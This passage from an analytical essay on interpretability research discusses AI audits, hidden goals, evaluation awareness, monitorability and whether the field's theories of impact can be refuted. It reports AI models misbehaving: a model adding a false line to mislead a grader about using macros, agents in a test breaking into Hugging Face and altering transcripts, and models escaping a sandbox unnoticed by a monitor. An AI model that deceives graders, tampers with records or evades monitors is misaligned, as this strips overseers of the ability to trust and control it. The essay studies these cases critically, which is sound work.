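Fraser-Taliente's team went back to the model with the invented Oxford paper and had it examined by an AI investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original exercise. This time they trained the autoencoder and an SAE only on general text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator found the hidden goal in 12–15% of runs when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

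In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations that connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked the model's odd habits. The result answers part of Nanda's objection, because the investigator couldn't have searched the documents. The autoencoder that wrote the descriptions had learned their content indirectly, since it started as a copy of the model, but an auditor of a real model could use a copy in the same way.

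A success rate of 12–15% can still be useful, because a developer can run an AI investigator many times. If the runs are independent and each has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 72%, compared with 26% if each has a 3% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

Two of the researchers' choices may have made the task easier. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for the biases of reward models. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of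 evidence their method produces.

Ordinary search still worked well when investigators could use it. Those who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often looked up "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The autoencoder added nothing and was nearly a distraction. Investigators who could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched the data from those stages.

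### Suspicions a model doesn't mention

After the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic needed a way to measure how often its models suspected they were being tested without saying so. In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente's team took fifty points from each transcript, described the activations at each, and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

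The measure counts a transcript if any of fifty descriptions mentions a test, so it is sensitive to mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious. To measure this problem, the researchers applied the method to fifty coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

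Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they added a steering vector for awareness of tests and fell when they subtracted it. It also tended to fall when they made tests more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory, though some of these differences were small enough to be chance. The results are good evidence that the measure tracks something like suspicion, but it doesn't show how much suspicion there is. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model expressed openly, probably because the fifty points missed the short passage where the model expressed it.

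By November 2026, Anthropic regularly included internal evidence of this kind in its system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a second AI scored the investigator's findings. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

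The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company didn't report how the suspicion had changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least produced an estimate, from 0% to roughly 8%. Measuring suspicion alone is easier, but readers can't use it to judge how far to discount a good test result.

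### Finding a problem and explaining it

Interpretability has been better at explaining problems than at finding them or showing that there are none. In the audits of Anthropic's models, researchers usually noticed odd behaviour first, then examined the model's internals to work out the cause.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations referred to that language long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as not really an English speaker. This suggested a problem with the training data, and when the researchers searched for one, they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions led to a fault that developers could correct, which supports the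 method more strongly than the plausibility of the descriptions alone.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the mismatch, so it might have been lying about what the tool had returned. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result. They referred to deception only at the point where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The researchers then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. SAEs have been disappointing for finding problems, but here they provided a check on the descriptions, which come from a less trustworthy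 method.

In the third, less innocent case, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. Its activations contained references to a grader and to misleading it, though its written reasoning mentioned neither. The false line was suspicious by itself, and the activations made an innocent mistake less likely. This resembles Google DeepMind's proposal to gather evidence about one suspicious action at a time.

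Anthropic chose to publish these cases, which are about its own method. In *Would this change your answer?*, older Claude models could often guess the cause in such cases from the behaviour alone. Examining a model's internals can still help to choose between guesses when the model's own account isn't reliable.

The evidence that interpretability helps find problems in the first place is more mixed. Black-box tools performed best in AuditBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The 8% result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best example of using a model's internals to find something that ordinary tests had missed, though the steering may have contributed to the behaviour.

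Investigators can't always use interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board in its investigation. The agents had successfully made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, and the main model was no longer available even for questioning.

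Internal evidence would be most useful when a model has tampered with transcripts, but current tools would have been hard to apply to an incident of this size. A natural language autoencoder generates around 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in even one transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so investigators would have had to guess where to look. OpenAI said that its existing monitor, which checks models' written reasoning, would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

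### Showing that a model is safe

Developers most want an audit to show that a model has no serious hidden problem, and interpretability has contributed least to this. An incomplete list of features can't prove that something is absent, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the method often misses problems. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and uses a method that detects 58% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, and at that rate finding nothing would leave the chance at about 8%.

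Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues more broadly that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models had, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes mainly to the assessment, which also includes many behavioural tests. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

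METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

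METR was judging the whole case, not interpretability in particular. But if audits could show that a model was safe, the reviewers wouldn't have needed to rely on its limited abilities. Those limits will provide less reassurance as models improve, so the case for safety will have to depend more on audits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found that other ways of watching models are also getting weaker. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast of how audits, monitoring and investigations could become harder, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model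 is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Most monitors are AIs that read another AI's actions, its written reasoning or both.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

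In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

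These results strengthen the case for looking inside models, because an auditor who can't rely on written reasoning has fewer alternatives. They don't make the internal tools more accurate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is also relevant to the problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model is suspicious in nearly every test, auditors have too few unsuspicious transcripts for comparison. They have to write more convincing tests, or change the model's activations and then work out whether changing them caused what they see.

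## Whether many theories of impact shield a research agenda from refutation

Auditing has more evidence behind it than most entries on Nanda's 2022 list, but interpretability still can't show that a model is safe. A supporter can accept this and point to the other entries. That may be a good reply, because a tool that fails at one job can succeed at another, but it may also let supporters avoid ever conceding that the agenda has failed.

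Someone who relies on the whole list claims that at least one of its nineteen routes to lower risk will work. A critic who refutes five of the routes hasn't refuted this claim. Whether those refutations should worry a supporter depends on what the routes have in common.

### Nineteen routes with a 5% chance each

Suppose each of the nineteen routes has a 5% chance of working. (The probabilities in this example are illustrations, not estimates.) If the routes are independent, the failure of one is no evidence about the others. The chance that all nineteen fail is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one works is about 62%.

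Now suppose every route needs the same prerequisite, such as a correct way of dividing a network into parts, and researchers have a 20% chance of finding it. If they find it, each route has an independent 25% chance of working. Each route's overall chance is still 20% × 25% = 5%. But the chance that at least one works is 20% × (1 − 0.75¹⁹), or just under 20%, and adding routes could not raise it above 20%.

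The gap widens as routes fail. The table gives the chance that at least one of the remaining routes works:

| Failures so far | Independent routes | Shared prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 20% |
| 5 | 51% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.3% |

If the routes are independent, five failures leave fourteen of the nineteen routes, and the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If the routes share a prerequisite, the failures are also evidence that the prerequisite is missing. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the prerequisite holds in 200, and the first five routes all fail in about 47 of those (200 × 0.75⁵). They always fail in the other 800. After five failures, the prerequisite therefore holds in 47 worlds out of 847, or 5.6%. In those worlds, at least one of the other fourteen routes works 98% of the time, so the overall chance that one of them works is about 5.5%.

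A success would also be more informative if the routes shared a prerequisite, because it would prove that the prerequisite holds and raise the chance of every remaining route from 5% to 25%. If the routes were independent, the others would stay at 5%.

A supporter who responds to the failure of five theories of impact by pointing to the fourteen that remain is fairly safe if the theories are independent, but badly mistaken if they aren't. Independent theories make an agenda robust, much as unrelated products do for a company. Criticism still counts against such an agenda, but it is slow and takes a lot of work, because anyone can add a theory in minutes while testing one properly can take months.

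Criticizing a list of theories is pointless if supporters can always add more. One reader of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* commented that the whole field was a test of the post, that some of the theories wouldn't work out, and that people might discover others. It is hard to see how the post could fail that test. If the routes are independent, adding five new ones at 5% each would bring the chance that at least one works back to 62%. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how research agendas change over time, including when supporters may make such replacements. But even a fixed list is hard to refute if nobody has worked out what its theories depend on.

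### What the real routes have in common

Nanda warned that some of his entries overlapped, and Segerie's replies in the appendix to *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* suggest how much. Segerie's only reply to the entry on eliciting latent knowledge was that his objections to three other entries applied. If the nineteen entries amount to six separate routes, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%, even if the six are independent.

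An entry that can succeed only if another one does adds nothing to the total. Segerie thought this was true of the force-multiplier entry, but he probably overstated this. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of its activations to find a fault in the training data. They could do this without being able to certify a model as safe.

The other entries share several prerequisites to different degrees:

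| Prerequisite | Routes that depend on it heavily | Routes that depend on it less |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly complete, correct description of the network | Auditing a finished model, microscope AI, coordination | Force multiplier, evidence about threats |
| Tools that work on a model with something to hide | Auditing for deception, tools in the loss | Changing the culture of machine learning |
| People who act on the findings | Audits, regulation, coordination | Tools in the loss |
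| Success before AI is too powerful to control | Nearly all | Few, if any |

Lucius Bushnaq defended the field while admitting that it had so far done badly on the first of these. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he said that most published interpretability was "very, very bad", but that doing it well was quite feasible. He thought researchers who asked what a particular neuron does were assuming that neurons are the basic variables of the computation, and he saw no evidence for that. His defence of the aim is reasonable, but it also means that one mistake about units could have undermined work on many routes to impact at once. Sparse autoencoders were a second attempt at the same prerequisite, so a supporter can't count them as a separate chance of success.

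The last prerequisite is timing. Amodei wrote of succeeding at interpretability "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". A supporter who comes to expect such models within two years should lower their estimates for almost every entry at the same time.

Segerie also raised the same objection to five routes, writing "Not the most direct way" about auditing, coordination, a coordinated slowdown, human feedback and cultural change. If simpler methods are better in all five cases, they may well be better in others too. The objection suggests that the next researcher may do more good outside interpretability, but it doesn't show that any route will fail.

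Still, the entries on the real list are less closely linked than those in the example with one prerequisite. Roughly nine need nearly complete understanding, five need reliable detection, and four need one informative result. (The remaining entry asks whether anyone needs a theory of impact.) Suppose the nine share one prerequisite and the five share another. As before, each prerequisite has a 20% chance of being met, and each entry that depends on it then has a 25% chance of working. If the other four are independent at 5% each, the chance that at least one of the eighteen works is about 44%. If a critic proves that nearly complete understanding is impossible, nine entries fail at once, but the chance drops only to 31%.

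Google DeepMind's team took roughly this position when it gave up on complete reverse engineering and kept more modest aims. The calculation favors the field because it leaves out timing, which all three groups share. Critics may not have to refute the entries one by one, because a good argument against a prerequisite can remove half the list. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about complex systems was of this kind.

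### The case for many weak reasons

Some people think relying on many weak reasons is a better way to make uncertain decisions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, works out what each implies, and limits the influence of the uncertain ones.

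Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar. They then cut the space charity's estimate by 95% because the calculations are speculative, 75% for possible incompetence, 80% because experts are sceptical and 95% for the poor record of similar charities, which together divide it by 8,000. The space charity can still have the higher estimate because the number of future lives is so large. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak argument for the space charity, and chooses the vaccine charity because expert opinion and track record favour it.

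Karnofsky worried about long chains of reasoning because one missing or badly estimated step can ruin them. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them. Hanson gave each of its ten steps a 50–80% chance, which implies a 0.1–11% chance that all ten hold. If one step actually had a chance of one in 100,000, that estimate would be at least 50,000 times too high. Nanda had a similar worry about relying on a single fragile theory of change.

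Karnofsky noted that his view overlapped with that of Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee trained as a mathematician. Sinick had found that his opinions kept swinging when he relied on one strong argument. As an example, he gave six weak arguments for the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings, such as that the degree signals intelligence, and found a plausible objection to each. If the objections are independent and each has an even chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is under 2%. Sinick was only about 90% confident in the claim, because some of the objections overlapped.

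He also accepted that the method fails when a single hidden cause produces all the reasons. For example, an investor may notice that an industry is growing, that colleagues like it and that impressive people are joining it, when a bubble is causing all three. Interpretability could have a similar bubble. If people join because the puzzles are attractive, the field will fill with clever people who are good at thinking of reasons to pursue it.

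Karnofsky and Sinick both meant to weigh reasons for and against. Karnofsky's perspectives can count against an option, and Sinick advised people to ask their opponents for weak arguments too. Nanda collected only reasons in favour, so his list, though fair for his purpose, isn't yet an example of cluster thinking. Segerie complained that a list of theories of impact should also explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. A cluster thinker would also consider how the field has performed compared with simpler methods and how many people already work in it.

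Karnofsky acknowledged that people who use his approach often end up recommending an action without being able to explain their reasons fully. This gives critics little to attack. He thought sequence thinking was better for discussion because it makes assumptions explicit, and that the world probably needed more of it. So even if researchers choose interpretability for many weak reasons, critics can fairly ask them to lay out at least one as an explicit chain of steps.

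A long list may also persuade fewer people than a short one. The online discussion *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* suggests that people judge a set of arguments by its weakest member, or by its strongest if they like the speaker. Something like this happened to Nanda's list. Segerie attacked the idea of looking at random parts of a model, while Nanda defended the general point that interpretability can help in several ways.

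### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* describes a warning sign for this sort of reasoning. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but more likely he loves opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

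This holds even when two goals tend to go together. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best thrower, because elite athletes specialise and throwing depends on more than general fitness. Lewis thought convergence was less surprising when there were few options, the goals were very closely related, or a few options were far better than the rest. Otherwise, he recommended searching directly for whatever serves the goal.

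Suppose a researcher can choose among ten fields. If two goals are unrelated, the field that is best for one has only a 10% chance of being best for the other. With a third unrelated goal, the chance that it is best for all three is 1%. Someone who claimed that interpretability was the best route to reliable audits, good regulation and a more careful research culture should therefore be suspicious of that coincidence. Nanda claimed only that interpretability could help with each. Lewis considered such weaker claims much less suspect. For instance, he found it plausible that a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better for health and the environment, but not that it is best in every respect, including taste.

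Segerie's demand to pursue each goal directly is stricter. He took it from advice to donors, who do better to buy good feelings and good results separately than to look for one donation that provides both. But an option can be best overall without being best for any single goal. Suppose a year of interpretability work adds 5 units of progress to each of three equally important goals, while a year of specialised work adds 10 units to one of them. Interpretability then adds more in total, 15 units against 10. If it adds only 2 units to each goal, it adds less, 6 units against 10. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so choosing between the two kinds of work requires an estimate of the size of the benefits.

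Lewis also warned against dismissing people because they seem biased, since a biased person can still be right. He suggested looking at which came first, the interest or the cause. If people who discovered the opera before they began to care about welfare are much more likely to call it best for welfare than people who cared about welfare first, that suggests bias in one group or the other. One could make the same comparison for interpretability, between researchers who came for the puzzles and people who cared about AI risk first and then chose a field.

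### The charge of a motte and bailey

A list with both modest and bold entries makes it easy to slide from one kind of claim to the other. In the discussion of Segerie's post, a commenter accused Ngo and people who argued like him of using a "motte and bailey", which means promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest, more defensible one when challenged. The commenter agreed that understanding networks better would be great, but didn't think most leading research was achieving this in a way that would help safety any time soon.

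Ngo answered that he would have liked more careful claims to respond to. In much of his post, Segerie said he did not see how some technique would help, and Ngo replied that of course nobody sees how until someone invents the technique. He added that people have very different standards for what is useful and for what counts as evidence about the long term. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no promising alternative, and he said he would welcome a solid case for other fields.

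The commenter replied that people had been saying similar things for more than seven years, and that the successes had not matched the effort. But the commenter assumed Ngo had already taken this into account, and so thought it probably wasn't why they disagreed.

In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Ngo made a bold claim rather than retreating to a modest one. He called interpretability "our clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning, which a critic could refute by finding a better bet. His point about uninvented techniques is a fair reply to Segerie's wording, but it would defend any other field just as well. The commenter's last remark shows the difficulty with Ngo's view. If seven disappointing years didn't count against it, he needed to say how many would, and neither of them suggested a number.

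A motte and bailey, where people defend an ambitious claim by falling back on a modest one, can also arise in a field without anyone changing position. A student may join because of one claim on Nanda's list, that the work could produce reliable audits, and later hear someone else defend the work with another claim on the list, that understanding is never useless.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) counted even informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, including work that drew on intuition. He concluded that there was "very little room" to say that interpretability itself isn't helpful. He is right under this definition, but only because it includes almost any improvement that began with studying a network.

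On safety, Potts was much harder on his own field and said he had no success story. He discussed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit behind the behaviour. If cutting-edge interpretability had played a meaningful part, he wrote, he would have been convinced that it was going to work for safety.

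This test is useful because interpretability can fail it. But under Potts's broad definition, the informal analysis was also interpretability, so the same episode could count as a success or a failure depending on which definition he used. Under the narrow definition, the repair of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies comes closer to passing, though that was a smaller problem and the account comes from Anthropic itself.

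Some fallback reasons are even harder to test. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant wondered whether the work might be good practice for something great even if it wasn't very good for safety. That could be true, but no failure of the tools would count against it, and much other technical work is good practice too. The same dialogue recommended using the methods for something immediately useful, where failure would be visible.

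### Whether basic science needs a theory of impact

In his most general entry, Nanda asks in what world it wouldn't help to understand how these systems work. One answer is a world where understanding helps people build dangerous AI faster than it helps them control it. As evidence that the field is useful, Potts pointed out that researchers used what they had learned about induction heads to design better language models, and that the discovery of "register tokens" improved models that process images. He is right that these findings were useful, but they made models more capable without obviously making them safer.

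He also encouraged his colleagues with a list of fields once considered irrelevant, starting with theoretical physics, "until the atomic bomb". Segerie later came to think that interpretability probably wouldn't speed up AI much, so there is no strong evidence that this harm is large. But understanding can increase risk as well as reduce it, so the usefulness of knowledge isn't enough to show that it reduces risk overall.

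The benefit could also come too late. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes supporters of full understanding as betting on a benefit that they can't fully specify in advance. If they name neither the benefit nor a date, a lack of results can never count against them. A date makes refutation possible. In 2025 Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. If nothing like it exists in 2035, that hope will have failed, even if someone finds a use for the research in 2060.

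One can also judge interpretability purely as science. One of Ngo's criteria was rapid feedback from reality, which is of little use if researchers can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. By that standard, it counts against the field that features from networks with random weights often scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained ones. More encouragingly, Gao's group used a circuit to correctly predict which lists would confuse a model.

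So observations can count against interpretability as basic science without anyone writing down a theory of impact. Someone who argues that good science will reduce the risk from AI, or will do so better than other work, does need one. Lewis left room for a defence of Ngo's view by accepting that some things are so hard to estimate directly that an indirect measure does better. Perhaps nobody can predict which research will make AI safe, and the depth of a field's problems is a better guide than any worked-out plan. Testing that would require looking at all the deep fields of the past, including those that never helped with an urgent problem, but Ngo's examples, electricity and astronomy, are both successes.

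### What would make the list refutable

Supporters would have to rank the routes or, better, give each a rough weight. Suppose one route has a 40% chance of working and eighteen others have 1% each, all independent. The chance that at least one works is about 50%. Refuting all eighteen minor routes lowers it to 40%, while refuting only the main route lowers it to about 17%. Nanda's discussion group did rank the theories. It placed auditing for deception second and predicting future systems seventh, and these were the two that Segerie attacked at greatest length. But Nanda told readers not to take the ratings seriously, and when he later wrote that some theories were much more important than others, he didn't say which.

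They would also have to state what each route depends on, so that everyone knows which entries would fail together. Suppose auditing a finished model, coordination and microscope AI all need nearly complete understanding. Anyone who accepts this should lower their confidence in all three if a good test suggests that such understanding isn't possible. Treating the next entry as an independent chance of success would repeat the mistake in the shared-prerequisite example.

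Each route needs a failure condition, a result that would lead its supporters to give it up. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to setting one for SAEs. They expected probes that used a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, found that they did worse, and published the result. But they tested only one tool, and a supporter of the wider route can always wait for the next one. A failure condition for the route itself would also need a deadline. For auditing, the condition might be that by 2030, investigators who can examine a model's internals still find no more hidden problems in blind trials than investigators who can't.

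Finally, someone has to compare the routes with alternatives, because other fields can produce long lists too. Within two years of Nanda's post, people had published theories of impact for the science of deep learning and for AI auditing. Suppose a valuable field has a 95% chance of attracting such a list and a useless one has an 80% chance. Someone who thought interpretability had a 50% chance of being valuable should then raise that estimate only to about 54% on learning that a list exists. For each route, a useful comparison would estimate what the best other method could achieve with the same people and subtract any harm.

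Critics have to meet these conditions too. Segerie gave no weights, dependencies or failure conditions for the projects he recommended instead, so his list of alternatives is about as hard to refute as Nanda's list of theories of impact.

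## Whether the move to modest claims was a correction or an evasion

In 2022 some interpretability researchers hoped to show that a whole model was safe. By the end of 2025 one of the best-known teams hoped instead to explain individual cases of bad behaviour. Good scientists change their claims when the evidence goes against them, but so do people protecting a failing idea, and Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell the two apart.

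### Lakatos's account of research programmes

Karl Popper argued that honest scientists state in advance what would make them give up a theory. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that refutation alone can't be a reason to drop a theory, because every theory conflicts with some observations from the start. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes.

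Each programme has a "hard core" that its supporters have decided not to give up. They surround it with a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. In Lakatos's imaginary example, Newton's laws are the core, and a planet strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on it, works out where the small planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If astronomers still can't find it, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. He never doubts the laws, but each suggestion gives astronomers something new to look for.

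Lakatos called a series of revisions to a theory progressive if each one predicts more than the last and at least some of the new predictions come true. In a degenerating programme, supporters only explain what has already happened. He gave an example of each in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk from 1973. Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return 72 years later, and it did. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards. Lakatos also objected to purely verbal repairs, in which people reinterpret a theory so that it no longer conflicts with the evidence but predicts less.

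For interpretability, the hard core might be that trained networks contain structure people can find and understand. The protective belt would include assumptions about what that structure is made of and which tools can find it. When researchers saw that many neurons respond to unrelated things, Elhage and colleagues developed the idea of superposition rather than conclude that there was no such structure. Superposition implied that searching for directions in activation space should reveal clearer features than looking at neurons. In 2023 researchers used an SAE to find thousands of features in a small model, and progress of this kind surprised even Segerie. The revision was progressive by Lakatos's standard. The success seems less impressive now that researchers have found features in networks with random weights that score about as well.

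### Where a plan differs from a theory

Lakatos wanted to know whether a research programme was producing knowledge. A theory of impact also includes a plan for what people should do, and that plan can fail even when the science succeeds, for example if developers ignore what researchers find. People can also abandon a plan because they have found an easier way to reach the same goal, without learning that they were wrong about networks.

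Lakatos wrote in a footnote that setbacks lead most scientists to leave for programmes with "cheaper successes", but that only a naive observer would consider the old programme eliminated. Google DeepMind's team left reverse engineering partly for this reason, and said it couldn't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and investment. Its departure is therefore only weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

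The biggest difference is time. In 1815 the chemist Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, counting hydrogen as one. When chemists later measured chlorine at 35.5, Prout's supporters blamed impurities and kept improving their purification methods. Rutherford and Soddy did not develop the missing idea until after 1910: a substance can behave as one element in every chemical reaction and still be a mixture. Lakatos thought there had never been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. Few people who worry about AI would accept a safety plan that might take 95 years, so its supporters need to give a date, which Lakatos did not require.

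### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years that would work even on very advanced systems. He imagined a checkup that would probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and much else. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as doctors do. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

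Nanda argued a month later that no current method would be highly reliable, but this doesn't contradict the goal. A tool that found 80% of problems would detect most of them but fall far short of the 99.9% Nanda had in mind.

Anthropic's goal can be checked because it has a date, but Amodei did not define "problems" or say how often a tool has to succeed to be reliable. If the planted behaviours in AuditBench are a fair sample, the company's published tools were well short of the goal in 2026. Even in the one group of models where tools that use a model's internals helped, investigators failed more often than they succeeded. The three tools that didn't help an AI predict the effects of editing a prompt are also a warning, because Anthropic's researchers had chosen them since they had helped in earlier auditing exercises.

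These results don't mean that Anthropic has given up the goal. In early December 2026 it had either a few weeks or a little over a year left, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. If the company later declared success based on a few good cases, such as the explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, that would be an evasion. A fair test would be to report how often its tools find problems that investigators don't already know about.

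### Casper's ten predictions

In May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The company published its SAE study of Claude 3 Sonnet about two weeks later. Casper gave a 99% chance that people would look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense. He gave 95% to "streetlight" edits, which are changes to the model chosen because they are easy to make, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. He gave between 5% and 25% to each of his other seven predictions, which were mostly closer to practical use, such as fixing a harmful behaviour or flagging unusual inputs.

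In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that Anthropic had done the first three things and none of the other seven. He then scored the paper. If he had given something a probability *p*, the paper earned 1 − *p* for doing it and lost *p* for not doing it:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

The score of −0.74 equals the number of things Anthropic did, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. He said the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the shortfall was less than one item. If the seven harder predictions were independent, his own probabilities gave a 33% chance that none of them would come true. The score is therefore weak evidence that the research was going badly.

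Casper's stronger complaint was that Anthropic hadn't compared SAEs with other methods on practical tasks. He began to wonder whether the work was "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible without making AI safer. He also accused Anthropic of generalizing from hand-picked examples. One commenter answered that the company's researchers had been clear about how much work remained. Another thought it was important in itself to learn whether the method worked on larger models.

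People also bet in a small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on whether researchers anywhere would, within a year, achieve at least eight of the ten on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025, but that result doesn't show how far short of eight they fell.

### Who changed their claims

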